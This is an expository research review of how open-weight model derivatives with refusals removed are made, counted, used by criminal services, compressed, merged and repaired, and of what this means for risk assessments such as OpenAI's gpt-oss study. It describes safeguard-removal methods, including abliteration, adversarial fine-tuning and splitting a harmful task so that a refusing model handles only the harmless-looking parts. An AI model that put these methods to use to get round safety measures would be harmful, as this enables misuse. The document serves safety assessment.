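OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method before running the final experiments on gpt-oss. One was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. It saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and records from a trial run on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

Several requests concerned the test on errors in published protocols. In earlier evaluations, o3 had outperformed the experts on the other three biology tests, so a model's result on this one could decide whether OpenAI classed the model as High. METR asked for checks on the test itself, and OpenAI replaced an early version that had overestimated what models could do. OpenAI also added training data closer to the test, which made the imitation attacker stronger. Another request was for refusal rates before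 and after fine-tuning, so that readers could distinguish refusal from inability.

METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the other, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it makes such decisions through a holistic process. When METR followed up, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not disclose the thresholds, its reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

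The study's central conclusion is that the most dangerous version of gpt-oss OpenAI could make stayed below a certain threshold. Without knowing where that threshold is, outsiders cannot tell whether the model fell far short of it or would have crossed it with slightly better training. This also makes a capability discount hard to apply, because a loss of five points matters much more near the threshold than far from it.

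By design, METR's review did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, and it says its conclusions did not change.

METR also points to a case that the threat model leaves out. A biology start-up with more resources than the imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publish the new weights. An attacker could then start from that model without needing the start-up's money or expertise. Tse and colleagues' upper envelope would include such a model.

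### Knowledge that the original model lacks

Fine-tuning gpt-oss in biology mostly gave access to knowledge the model already had or could look up. Teaching a model facts it never learned is a different task, and some developers hope to make it hard by leaving dangerous material out of pretraining.

OpenAI had done a mild version of this by filtering harmful material from the pretraining data and roughly halving the amount taken from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving had mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced this way, and compared the two models. The models did about equally well on general and biology tests, so the reduction had little visible effect.

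O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more thoroughly and measured the effect directly. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data. For others, they filtered out documents containing terms linked to biological threats, which removed 8 to 9 percent of documents at the strictest setting. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general tests but did much worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology, which are harmless themselves but stand in for hazardous knowledge.

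The team then acted as attackers and fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific text about the subjects that had been filtered out. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. The filtering also remained effective after fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid one of the rival safeguards.

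Narrow training can therefore be a slow way to supply knowledge that a model lacks, though it is harder to say how slow. Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the tokens in each model's original training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands more. They think good data is a more serious obstacle. The dataset behind their attack contained about 24,000 documents, and its creators had spent more than $200,000 on it and related materials. Data on real weapons would be harder to assemble because it would take rare expertise as well as money, though the money alone would not stop an attacker with the budget OpenAI assumes.

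An attacker may not need to put the knowledge into the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models did well on the same kind of question. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up, blocked this approach, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. This may help explain why a browser was so useful to gpt-oss in biology. The result also means that filtering protects best against misuse that depends on information an attacker can't easily find. The experiment probably overstates how far a search tool can replace missing knowledge, because picking out an answer from a short passage is much easier than finding and combining scattered sources.

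The results come from small models without instruction training, and from multiple-choice and similar short tests. Models of genetic sequences provide contrary evidence. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning could partly restore virus-related abilities that developers had tried to exclude by filtering, quickly in some cases and poorly in others.

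Filtering training data also seems to limit a model's harmful knowledge but not its willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested language models that other researchers had trained without toxic and other harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harmful behaviour than unfiltered models. They suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a scientific task, which only a small share of documents contain, whereas it can learn to comply from almost any text.

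An assessor should distinguish knowledge the original model never had from ability lost in fine-tuning. A test of the original model with its refusals removed already reflects the missing knowledge, so discounting the result for that gap would count the same weakness twice.

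## Surveys of the derivatives people publish and use

OpenAI built a dangerous derivative to test it, but anyone can download thousands that other people have made. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts. These were less than half a percent of the over two million models on the site at the time. The search terms also included "roleplay", so some of these models may never have had any refusals removed.

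Testing them all would have taken too much computing, so Sokhansanj chose 20. A script took models that could run on local hardware and ranked those in each family by size, with extra weight for releases from the previous six months. It kept the top model in each family, then the top 20 overall. This method favours large, recent models. The smallest of the 20 had about 14 billion parameters, while the most common size in the whole collection was about 8 billion.

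The 20 modified models and five unmodified ones then responded to 50 unsafe prompts, such as requests for phishing scripts. Counting partial compliance, the modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the prompts on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. The five unmodified models were not the originals of all 20, so this is not strictly a before-and-after comparison. One of the unmodified models complied with 39 percent of the prompts.

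Sokhansanj concludes that people don't have to give up capability to get compliance, but the evaluation hardly tested capability. It used only unsafe prompts, and it counted a model that gave fluent but wrong instructions as compliant. The closest thing to a measure of damage was the share of empty or nonsensical answers, which was 3.2 percent for the modified models and zero for the unmodified ones. That difference may come from compression rather than from removing refusals, because 12 of the 20 modified models, but none of the five unmodified ones, were in a file format used mainly for compressed copies.

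Five accounts received 60.6 percent of the 43.1 million downloads the study could track, and 20 accounts received 85.8 percent. (In the abstract, the 60 percent figure is for the top 5 percent of accounts, or about 65 accounts, but in the results it is for five accounts.) The typical downloaded derivative may therefore be much better or much worse than the typical published one.

### What the counts include

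Later counts seem to show rapid growth. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 in July. But two earlier surveys had found far more. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied criminal uses of uncensored models, and 10a Labs mapped who makes and copies them.

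| Source | Date of count | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models classed as uncensored from their descriptions, parent models and training data | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Repositories that matched a list of keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repositories from a keyword search, after an AI model had removed false matches | 12,360 |
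| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | more than 6,500 |

The numbers in the table differ mainly because the methods differ, so the drop between March and July 2026 doesn't show that almost half of these models disappeared. Even the two most recent counts aren't directly comparable, since NPR used one label and Stokel-Walker used three.

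Labels can be wrong or missing. 10a Labs' search returned 17,727 repositories, and its AI classifier rejected 30.3 percent of them as false matches. Nobody checked the classifier's decisions against human judgement. A keyword search also misses altered models whose labels don't indicate the change. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry from their weights, cites a measurement that more than 60 percent of models on Hugging Face list no parent model.

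Counting repositories overstates the number of separately altered models, mainly because many repositories hold compressed copies. Of the 12,360 repositories in 10a Labs' survey, only 3,471 (28 percent) held models whose makers had removed the safeguards themselves. The rest were 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. Three accounts had produced 52 percent of the compressed copies.

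Lin and colleagues' broader method counts any model without safeguards as uncensored, including some that nobody altered to remove refusals. Their most downloaded model, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model that never had safeguards. This definition is reasonable in a study of what criminals can use, but it makes the total a poor measure of refusal removal.

10a Labs' data provide the best evidence of growth because they use one method throughout and exclude copies. Until late 2025, people published about 89 newly altered models a month. Then a free tool made it possible to alter a model with a single command, and over the next four and a half months the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of accounts making these models grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Many newcomers presumably know little about how models work, so the quality of the typical derivative may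 now depend more on the tool than on its user.

### What criminal services use

Lin and colleagues looked for uncensored models in web services, in open-source applications and on underground forums. They used settings pages, user discussions and network traffic to identify 52 web services that ran on such models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 offered unrestricted chat, 10 offered hacking help or malicious code, and 8 offered sexual storytelling, with some overlap. They also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Twenty advertised applications, and in the rest experienced users explained how to build private ones.

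Not all of the 52 services are criminal, since erotic chat with a machine is legal in many countries, but Lin and colleagues report that one role-play service had hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse. Estimates of how many open-source applications are malicious vary just as widely. Lin and colleagues judged 14 of 229 to be malicious, or 6 percent, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs classed 411 of 1,643 as explicitly malicious, or 25 percent, including tools for hacking and fraud. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review the applications, while 10a Labs used an AI classifier and covered a later period.

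The services need quite different abilities. Role-play takes fluent writing and a consistent character, so a derivative that had lost ten points in mathematics would probably do it as well as before. Malicious code has to run, so the derivative that lost 53 points on a programming test in Young's experiments would be a poor choice for writing it, even if it complied with every request. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether the services' code worked or whether anyone used it in a successful attack. Their study therefore gives a good idea of what customers want, but not of how capable a model must be to provide it.

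It also gives reason to doubt that these operators accept whatever model they find first. In 85 percent of the malicious web services, the developers had chosen models whose advertised functions closely matched the service. Some developers had trained their own models. Of the 52 services, 37 also offered closed models or models that still had their safeguards. One role-play service reserved more powerful models, including closed ones, for customers who paid more.

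An operator can partly make up for a derivative's weakness by combining it with a stronger model. Sokhansanj cites researchers who produced basic ransomware with an uncensored model and then refined it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. They needed the derivative only for the part that the stronger model would have refused.

### Small models

A published derivative can be weak because its original was weak. At the usual 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card, while one with 70 billion needs about 140 gigabytes and does not fit. People who want to run models at home therefore choose small ones, and publishers supply them. About 1,750 of Sokhansanj's repositories held models with 8.1 billion weights, and 41 percent of 10a Labs' entries had between 3 and 8 billion.

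When most published derivatives are small models, their low average score is easy to mistake for damage from retraining. Suppose a large original scores 85 on a test and its refusal-removed version scores 84, while a small original scores 60 and its version scores 59. If nearly all published derivatives are like the small one, they will average about 59. Comparing that average with the large original's score would suggest a loss of 26 points, although removing refusals lowered each model's score by only one point. An assessor who subtracted 26 points from the large model's score to estimate its derivative's capability would be 25 points too low.

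Home hardware also limits fewer people than the popularity of small models suggests. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran daily scans for a year and found 152,137 internet addresses where anyone could access a popular program for running one's own models. Of the addresses they could classify by registered name, which were fewer than half, 57 percent belonged to cloud and hosting companies. The scans don't cover users who secured their servers, and most of the models may have been harmless. But they show that many people who run their own models rent the machine, and a renter can pay for a bigger one. 10a Labs also found a company that sells online access to uncensored models, so its customers don't need suitable hardware.

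### Compressed copies

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Weights that differed slightly become identical, which makes the model's calculations less exact. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 13 ways and gave every version the same tests. The table compares the uncompressed model with its three 3-bit versions.

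| Version | Reduction in file size | School mathematics | General knowledge | Following instructions | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | none | 77.63 | 63.50 | 78.93 | 69.47 |
| 3-bit, mildest | 73% | 74.07 | 62.31 | 79.14 | 68.78 |
| 3-bit, medium | 75% | 73.16 | 62.01 | 77.19 | 68.07 |
| 3-bit, harshest | 77% | 68.31 | 59.31 | 73.89 | 65.49 |

The harshest compression setting lowered scores by four points on average and by more than nine in mathematics. The largest average loss among Young's 42 refusal-removed derivatives was 4.2 points, so compression alone can do as much damage as a fairly bad refusal removal. The mildest setting lowered scores by less than one point on average, and its file was only slightly larger.

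Smaller models can fail almost completely when heavily compressed. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from the official library of the program that Xu and colleagues scanned for. Seven solved at most six of 164 programming tasks, although less compressed versions of the same models worked. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit copies of models with no more than 4 billion weights. Copies at 4 bits were much safer. Compression to 4 bits worsened perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only about 5 percent in the two models where Patodiya measured it.

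Patodiya rebuilt five of the broken files from the developers' weights and got exactly the same numbers, so the files weren't corrupt. The main cause was how the library had compressed them. A better method uses sample text to identify the most important weights and preserves them more accurately. For a 3-billion-weight Qwen coding model, this raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three of the four failing compression levels. Two other files, which volunteers had published, did badly because they lacked the template that marks where the user's message begins and ends. With the right template, their scores rose from 16 and 18 tasks to 98 and 101.

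The files in the official library were copies of the developers' own models, with no further fine-tuning by outsiders. If the same faults had appeared in a downloaded model with its refusals removed, a tester could easily have blamed the removal. For a fair comparison, the original and the derivative must be compressed to the same level by the same method and run with the correct template.

Compression can also give a home user a better model. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights needs about as much memory as an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits. If the larger model is much more capable before compression, it may well remain the better choice after losing a few points. Compression also did little to restore refusals in Lin and colleagues' tests, where compressed uncensored models answered 68 percent of harmful prompts without refusing, compared with 72 percent for the originals.

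It is unclear how many people use the compressed copies. Sokhansanj found that these copies made up 47.5 percent of repositories but only 10.1 percent of downloads, and concluded that users prefer uncompressed models. The download share is probably too low, because one account received 21.5 percent of all tracked downloads and is also the largest source of compressed copies in 10a Labs' survey. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated unlabelled models as uncompressed, which could explain the discrepancy.

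### Downloads and determined users

Download counts are weak evidence of use, and weaker evidence of misuse. Hugging Face counts downloads per repository and does not publish how many people made them. One person who starts a new cloud machine every day may download the same model every day, while a company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers. Some repositories have no public count. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks about 1,500 open models, describes the historical data as prone to "large variations and unexplainable features".

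Download counts also don't show what people use a model for. NPR notes that developers cannot see what people ask a model running on their own computers, and describes the evidence about how people use altered models as anecdotal. In one case, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. Security researchers have legitimate reasons to want the same models, and police may use them to simulate attacks.

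Convenience also strongly affects which models people use. One model family powers 30 percent of the applications that 10a Labs found, mainly because a popular library lets developers install it with one command. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before the surge in newly altered models. A few easily installed models may therefore matter more for everyday misuse than the thousands of others.

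Averages over repositories or downloads can be very misleading about what a determined user could find. A survey of repositories gives a failed experiment that nobody downloads the same weight as the best derivative on the site. A popular old model can dominate a survey of downloads even if much better ones are available. The models Lin and colleagues surveyed averaged 15,461 downloads, yet fewer than 8 percent had more than 10,000, and the ten most popular accounted for nearly half of the total.

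A determined user can test several models before choosing one, and the options now include large models. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested a recent open-weight model in September 2026 and found that it wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In November, Hugging Face still hosted at least two versions of that model that their publishers labelled abliterated or uncensored, though one publisher said its version still refused 7.5 percent of harmful requests. The site had removed one version marketed for cyberattacks, but removing a model from one site may not make it unavailable, since Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on other platforms too. Someone planning a serious attack has little reason to settle for the average 8-billion-weight derivative, so its weakness is poor evidence for discounting the larger model's capability.

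## Merging and other ways of recovering lost ability

Someone whose derivative has lost abilities can use several methods to restore them without starting again. These methods use the original model's weights, which are still available, or a little further training. Merging takes the least compute. In a typical harmless use, *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) merges a model trained on clinical text with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to combine medical knowledge with the ability to follow instructions.

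### How merging works

Most merging methods start from a task vector, which is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the original model's weights. Suppose a model has only two weights, which start at (1.0, 2.0), and fine-tuning on birdsong moves them to (1.6, 1.2). The task vector is then (0.6, −0.8).

Linear interpolation adds part of the task vector to the original:

merged weights = original weights + α × task vector

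An α of 0 gives the original model, an α of 1 gives the derivative, and an α of 0.5 gives the halfway merge, (1.3, 1.6). Spherical interpolation (SLERP) is a variant that follows a curve between the two models instead of a straight line, which keeps the overall size of the weights steadier.

Task arithmetic adds the task vectors of several derivatives:

merged weights = original weights + λ(α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …)

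Each τ is a task vector, each α sets how much of it to add, and λ scales the total. Suppose training on French moves the same original weights to (0.6, 1.4), which gives a second task vector of (−0.4, −0.6). With λ and every α at 1, the two vectors add up to (0.2, −1.4) and the merged weights are (1.2, 0.6). Both kinds of training lowered the second weight but moved the first in opposite directions, so most of the change to the first weight cancels out and both skills may suffer.

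A method called TIES is meant to reduce such conflicts. It sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. Then, for each weight, it picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. If we skip the first step, the combined change in the example is (0.6, −0.7) and the merged weights are (1.6, 1.3).

Another method, DARE, drops each change with probability *p* and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − *p*) to keep the average change the same. When someone merges two derivatives with *p* set to 0.9, only about one weight in a hundred keeps a change from both, so conflicts are rare. Abro and Tahir point out that steps that resolve conflicts do nothing when someone merges a single derivative with its original. In that case, TIES only removes small changes, and DARE only removes changes at random.

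### Why a merge can keep both skills

The approximation that explains forgetting also explains why interpolation can work. Near a minimum, the loss on old tasks rises with the square of the distance moved, so a merge that adds only a fraction α of the task vector keeps α² of the damage. If the fine-tuned weights are at a minimum for the new task, the merge loses only (1 − α)² of the gain. A merge at α = 0.5 therefore keeps 25 percent of the damage and 75 percent of the gain, while a merge at α = 0.7 keeps 49 percent of the damage and 91 percent of the gain.

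This reasoning fails when the two models are too far apart. A neural network multiplies weights together, so averaging two sets of weights doesn't average what the models do. Suppose the two-weight model multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second, so that the original, at (1.0, 2.0), doubles its input. A nearby model at (1.25, 1.6) also doubles its input, and its halfway merge with the original multiplies the input by 2.025, which is close to 2. A distant model at (4.0, 0.5) doubles its input too, but its halfway merge with the original is (2.5, 1.25), which multiplies the input by 3.125 instead of 2.

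Task arithmetic has a similar limit. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) shows that a task vector approximates a gradient under standard assumptions. After one training step from the same original model, each task vector is exactly the negative gradient of that task's loss times the learning rate. Adding two of these vectors to the original model gives the same weights as one step of training on both tasks together. With more training, the two tasks' gradients are computed at increasingly different weights, and the sum becomes a poorer substitute for joint training.

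### Successes and failures

One clear success comes from the study of animal sounds. NatureLM-audio, a LoRA derivative of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, identifies species from recordings. In *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models*, Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025) found that the model was right 60 to 80 percent of the time when they asked for only the common or only the scientific name. When they asked for both in one prompt, its accuracy was only 6 percent on a set of marine mammal recordings and 12 percent on a set of bird recordings. In one case it began to describe courtship behaviour instead of giving the second name.

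The task vector of a LoRA derivative is its low-rank addition, so the researchers could interpolate by reducing the multiplier on that addition. At an α of about 0.7, accuracy on the combined prompt rose to 45 percent for marine mammals and 63 percent for birds. The model gets a single name right at most 80 percent of the time, so 80 percent is roughly the ceiling for getting both right, and the merge closed more than half of the gap in each case. Below an α of 0.5, accuracy fell sharply because the model lost its knowledge of sounds.

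Marincione and colleagues also tested species from families missing from the training data, with 40 possible answers listed in the prompt. Merging raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) from 0.09 to 0.28. In a simpler version with two possible answers, the unmerged model rarely confused the species but often gave an answer that wasn't on the list. Its main problem was following instructions, a skill the original model could supply. The best α was about 0.4 in this version and 0.7 for the double names, so users have to search for a good α for each task.

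Harmon and colleagues had much less success when they merged three derivatives, each with about 7 billion weights, with their originals. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall, but adding even a small share of the original's weights made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worse and OpenThinker3-7B much worse. The researchers suspect that training had moved these models' weights further than is usual in merging studies. They also note that they merged only two models at a time, while others often merge eight or more. A simpler explanation is that the last two derivatives had little lost ability to recover. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's net loss was less than two points, and OpenThinker3-7B had gained more answers than it forgot.

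*ORBIT* (Verma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that distance matters. The researchers trained the one-billion-weight Gemma 3 model to recommend products by predicting a code for the next item in a customer's history. The model lost nearly all its measured ability with ordinary text in the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps. When they interpolated between the final model and the original, no setting gave good results on both text and recommendations. In a separate training run, saved copies of the model had lower text scores when more of their weights had changed sign since the start.

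The number of training steps predicts this distance poorly. NatureLM-audio was trained for about two million steps and still merged well, perhaps because LoRA limited how far its weights could move.

Verma and colleagues then tried merging during training. After each step, their program measures how far the current weights are from the original's and, if the distance is above a limit, averages the two sets. In the two-weight example, the derivative at (1.6, 1.2) is 1.0 from the original, so with a limit of 0.8 the program would move it back to (1.3, 1.6) and continue training from there. This method preserved much of the model's text ability and most of its skill at recommendations, and it worked better than averaging on a fixed schedule. As with mixing in old data, only someone who controls the training run can use it.

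Even where interpolation helps, it usually involves a trade-off. *CapTrack* (2026) compared linear interpolation, TIES and DARE on a Llama model trained for legal work, and every method lost some of the new skill as it restored old ones. *CFA* (2026) reports the same for a small model that navigates from images, and calls the trade-off unavoidable. However, that paper proposes a competing method, and stressing the weaknesses of merging helps its case. The trade-off can still be worthwhile. As α fell, NatureLM-audio got steadily worse at single names but improved far more on the combined prompt.

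### Merging published derivatives

Someone who wants a better model can also merge derivatives that other people have published. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested how well this works in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They took four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights and 12 published derivatives of each, including medical, financial, coding and foreign-language models and a few with their refusals removed. For each original, they drew 15 random sets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 derivatives, merged each set by six methods, and also merged all 12. They ran every merged model on 16 standard tests, mostly short multiple-choice ones.

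The table gives the average difference from the original's score, in percentage points, for three of the methods.

| Derivatives merged | Task arithmetic | TIES | Iso-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | −1.11 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.47 |
| 6 | +0.74 | +0.18 | −1.97 |
| 12 | +1.02 | +0.13 | −5.36 |

Only a quarter of the single derivatives beat their original, but every task-arithmetic merge of six or more derivatives did. In this experiment, task arithmetic in effect averaged the task vectors, so changes peculiar to one derivative mostly cancelled out. TIES stayed very close to the original. Iso-C, a newer method, gives every pattern in the combined change the same strength, which amplifies the weak ones. It moved the weights much further from the original than the other two methods, and its results worsened with each model added.

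A one-point gain over the original model is not much of a reason to merge derivatives, although merging several can apparently avoid the loss seen in a typical derivative. Hitit and colleagues also report that merges beat the best single derivative for three of the four original models. That claim is doubtful because, in the same results, 75 percent of one Qwen model's derivatives scored higher than the one listed as the best.

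An average over 16 general tests doesn't show whether a merge keeps each derivative's special skill. In a separate experiment, Hitit and colleagues merged specialists in mathematics and medicine, and the merged model did about as well in each field as a merge of specialists in that field alone. They conclude that merging works better when the derivatives have clearly different roles than when they are picked at random.

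Adding task vectors can also harm abilities that none of the derivatives were trained on. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) compared two ways of merging derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B. Models made by searching for the best amount of each task vector averaged 64.8 in grade-school mathematics and 41.7 in programming. Models made by freely adjusting the merged weights through further training averaged 74.5 and 49.8, about the same as the original Qwen3-1.7B.

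### Repairs after training

Abro and Tahir developed a repair that needs only the weights of the original model and its fine-tuned derivative. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion weights and a Llama model with 3 billion on seven tasks each, then gave each of the 14 derivatives nine tests on other subjects. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. The Qwen model trained on medical questions had the largest drop, from 93.0 to 1.1 percent in grade-school mathematics.

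Their method treats the change to each weight matrix as a sum of patterns with different strengths. It assumes that a few strong patterns carry the new skill and that the many weak ones are noise from training, so it deletes the weak ones. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength. If the strengths are 9, 5, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the median is 1.0 and the method keeps only the first two patterns. Iso-C does nearly the opposite, and its poor results fit the idea that weak patterns do harm. Deleting weak patterns would fail for a skill that depends on many of them.

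On average, Abro and Tahir's repair reversed 80.9 percent of each loss, and the derivatives kept 97.3 percent of their scores on the tasks they had trained for. Plain interpolation did about as well, reversing 76.3 percent and keeping 97.5 percent. It did slightly better on the collapsed mathematics score, which by their figures it brought back to about 86 percent, compared with about 82 for their own method. The advantage of their method was that it preserved more of the improvements that fine-tuning had accidentally made on other tests, 73.1 percent compared with 55.8.

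Interpolation therefore repaired one near-total collapse but not the one in Verma and colleagues' recommendation model. The size of a drop in score does not indicate whether merging can reverse it.

In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave the derivative's weights unchanged and attach a small network that corrects the derivative's internal activity just before output. Based on the prompt, a gate switches the correction on for general questions and off for questions in the derivative's own field. A second network generates the attachment's weights for each new derivative. The researchers trained this second network on nine other derivatives of the same original model, which they had already repaired.

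They report that repaired models reached 93.4 percent of their originals' average score on 15 general tests. The damaged models had kept 82.5 percent of that score before the repair, so the repair recovered about 62 percent of what they had lost, or 77 percent for three Qwen derivatives and 51 percent for three Llama derivatives. Some individual scores remained well below those of the original models. One Qwen derivative's scores on two programming tests had fallen from 56.1 to 1.8 and from 63.8 to zero, and the repair raised them only to 36.0 and 23.2.

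Some of the improvement is probably new learning. The researchers trained the attachments on labelled examples of general questions, and on one test a repaired Qwen model scored 70.4, compared with 51.4 for the original. Gains beyond the original score raise the average without restoring lost ability.

The most striking recovery used further training. Goedel-Prover-V2, built on Qwen3-32B, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Its long training in formal mathematics cut its accuracy on a general test of tool use from 89.4 to 4.6 percent. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* first tried merging it with Qwen3-32B, varying the mix in steps of 10 percent. As Qwen3-32B's share grew, tool use recovered but skill at proofs fell substantially.

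The researchers then trained Goedel-Prover on 100 examples in which a model searches a library of theorems and uses what it finds in a proof. Accuracy on the general test, which covers tools such as weather services and databases, rose to 83.8 percent, a recovery of 93 percent of the lost accuracy. The training examples were all about formal mathematics and used a different format for tool commands than the test did. Training on 1,000 or 18,000 examples gave no better result.

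This is strong evidence that the earlier training suppressed the model's ability to use tools but did not erase it, because a hundred examples about theorems could hardly have taught a model to use a weather service. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also given the same examples to a similar model that had never learned to use tools.

The retrained model did not fully recover the ability to refrain from calling a tool when none of those available suited the request. It did so only 21.7 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Qwen3-32B. All its training examples used a tool, so it had no examples of when not to. In a long task, an agent that keeps calling the wrong tools could waste much of its effort.

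| Repair | Share of loss recovered | New skill afterwards | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation (Abro and Tahir) | 76% | 97.5% of the derivative's score | The original's weights and a choice of α |
| Deleting weak patterns (Abro and Tahir) | 81% | 97.3% | The original's weights and minutes on one graphics processor |
| HyperRepair | 62% | 99.5% | Nine repaired derivatives of the same original, then 150 prompts per new model |
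| 100 examples of library search | 93% (tool use only) | Better on one proof test, slightly worse on another | 32 high-end processors and carefully filtered examples |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the models had lost different abilities. Abro and Tahir's figures also average the share recovered on each test, so a three-point loss counts as much as a ninety-point one. But all four methods need very little compute compared with pretraining a model. Abro and Tahir expect their repair to take only hours, even for a model with a trillion weights.

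### Whether refusals come back

A method that restores old abilities may also restore refusals that harmless fine-tuning has weakened. Abro and Tahir checked six of their derivatives. Training had lowered the share of harmful requests that four of them refused, and the repair reversed about 60 to 100 percent of that drop without using any safety data. Training had made the other two refuse more often. The repair returned one to its original's level and left the other a few points below its original.

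Other researchers restore refusals on purpose. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which merging reversed the safety losses from fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a narrower repair that transfers the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights.

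Merging a fine-tuned model back toward an original that refuses harmful requests would probably bring back some refusals along with the lost ability, because interpolation shrinks every part of the task vector equally. That is a drawback for someone who wants a model that complies with such requests. This is an inference from models whose refusals had weakened by accident, and deliberately removed refusals might behave differently.

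The risk of bringing back refusals is also limited. Careful refusal removal reduces general ability only slightly, so there may be little to recover. Some original models, such as GLM-5.2 in SaferAI's tests, hardly refuse at all. And repairs like the one for Goedel-Prover don't move the weights back toward the original model, so there is less reason to expect them to revive its refusals.

### Using both models

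Anyone who has a derivative of an open-weight model can usually download the original too, and use each for what it does well instead of repairing the derivative. For example, a NatureLM-audio user could ask for a species' common name and scientific name in separate prompts, then have the original Llama model put both answers into the format they need.

*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* used this approach to create its training examples. Goedel-Prover wrote good proofs but no longer searched the library, so the researchers used searches from Qwen3-32B, which searched well. Only 0.46 percent of Qwen3-32B's own proofs passed the computer's check. The researchers discarded those proofs and had Goedel-Prover write new ones from the same search results, and the share that passed rose to 21 percent.

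Running two models takes more memory, or more time if the user has to load them in turn. A LoRA derivative needs little extra of either, because the user can keep one copy of the original in memory and switch the low-rank addition on and off. HyperRepair's gate does something similar automatically for each prompt.

When the task is harmful, the original model may refuse its share of the work. Users can sometimes avoid this by giving it only the parts that look harmless, as in the ransomware experiment that Sokhansanj describes. A test of the derivative alone can therefore underestimate what its user could do.

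Some long tasks are hard to split between one model that plans and another that has specialised knowledge, because every decision requires that knowledge. Each plan depends on details the specialised model would identify, so the user would have to pass information back and forth at every step. Any detail that one model left out would be missing from the other's next decision.

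## What current risk assessments and rules require

Developers decide largely for themselves whether to test altered versions of a model before publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Safety organisations and European rules now call for such tests in some form. They offer much less guidance on whether an assessor may lower a risk estimate because altered versions tend to lose ability.

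### What developers report

Casper and colleagues used Hugging Face's download figures for 15 October 2025 to identify the ten most downloaded organisations that had released a general model that year. They then read the technical report for each organisation's most popular model. Six of the ten reports described some selection of training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported tests of tampering, meaning deliberate changes to a model's weights or internal activity. No report described training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages.

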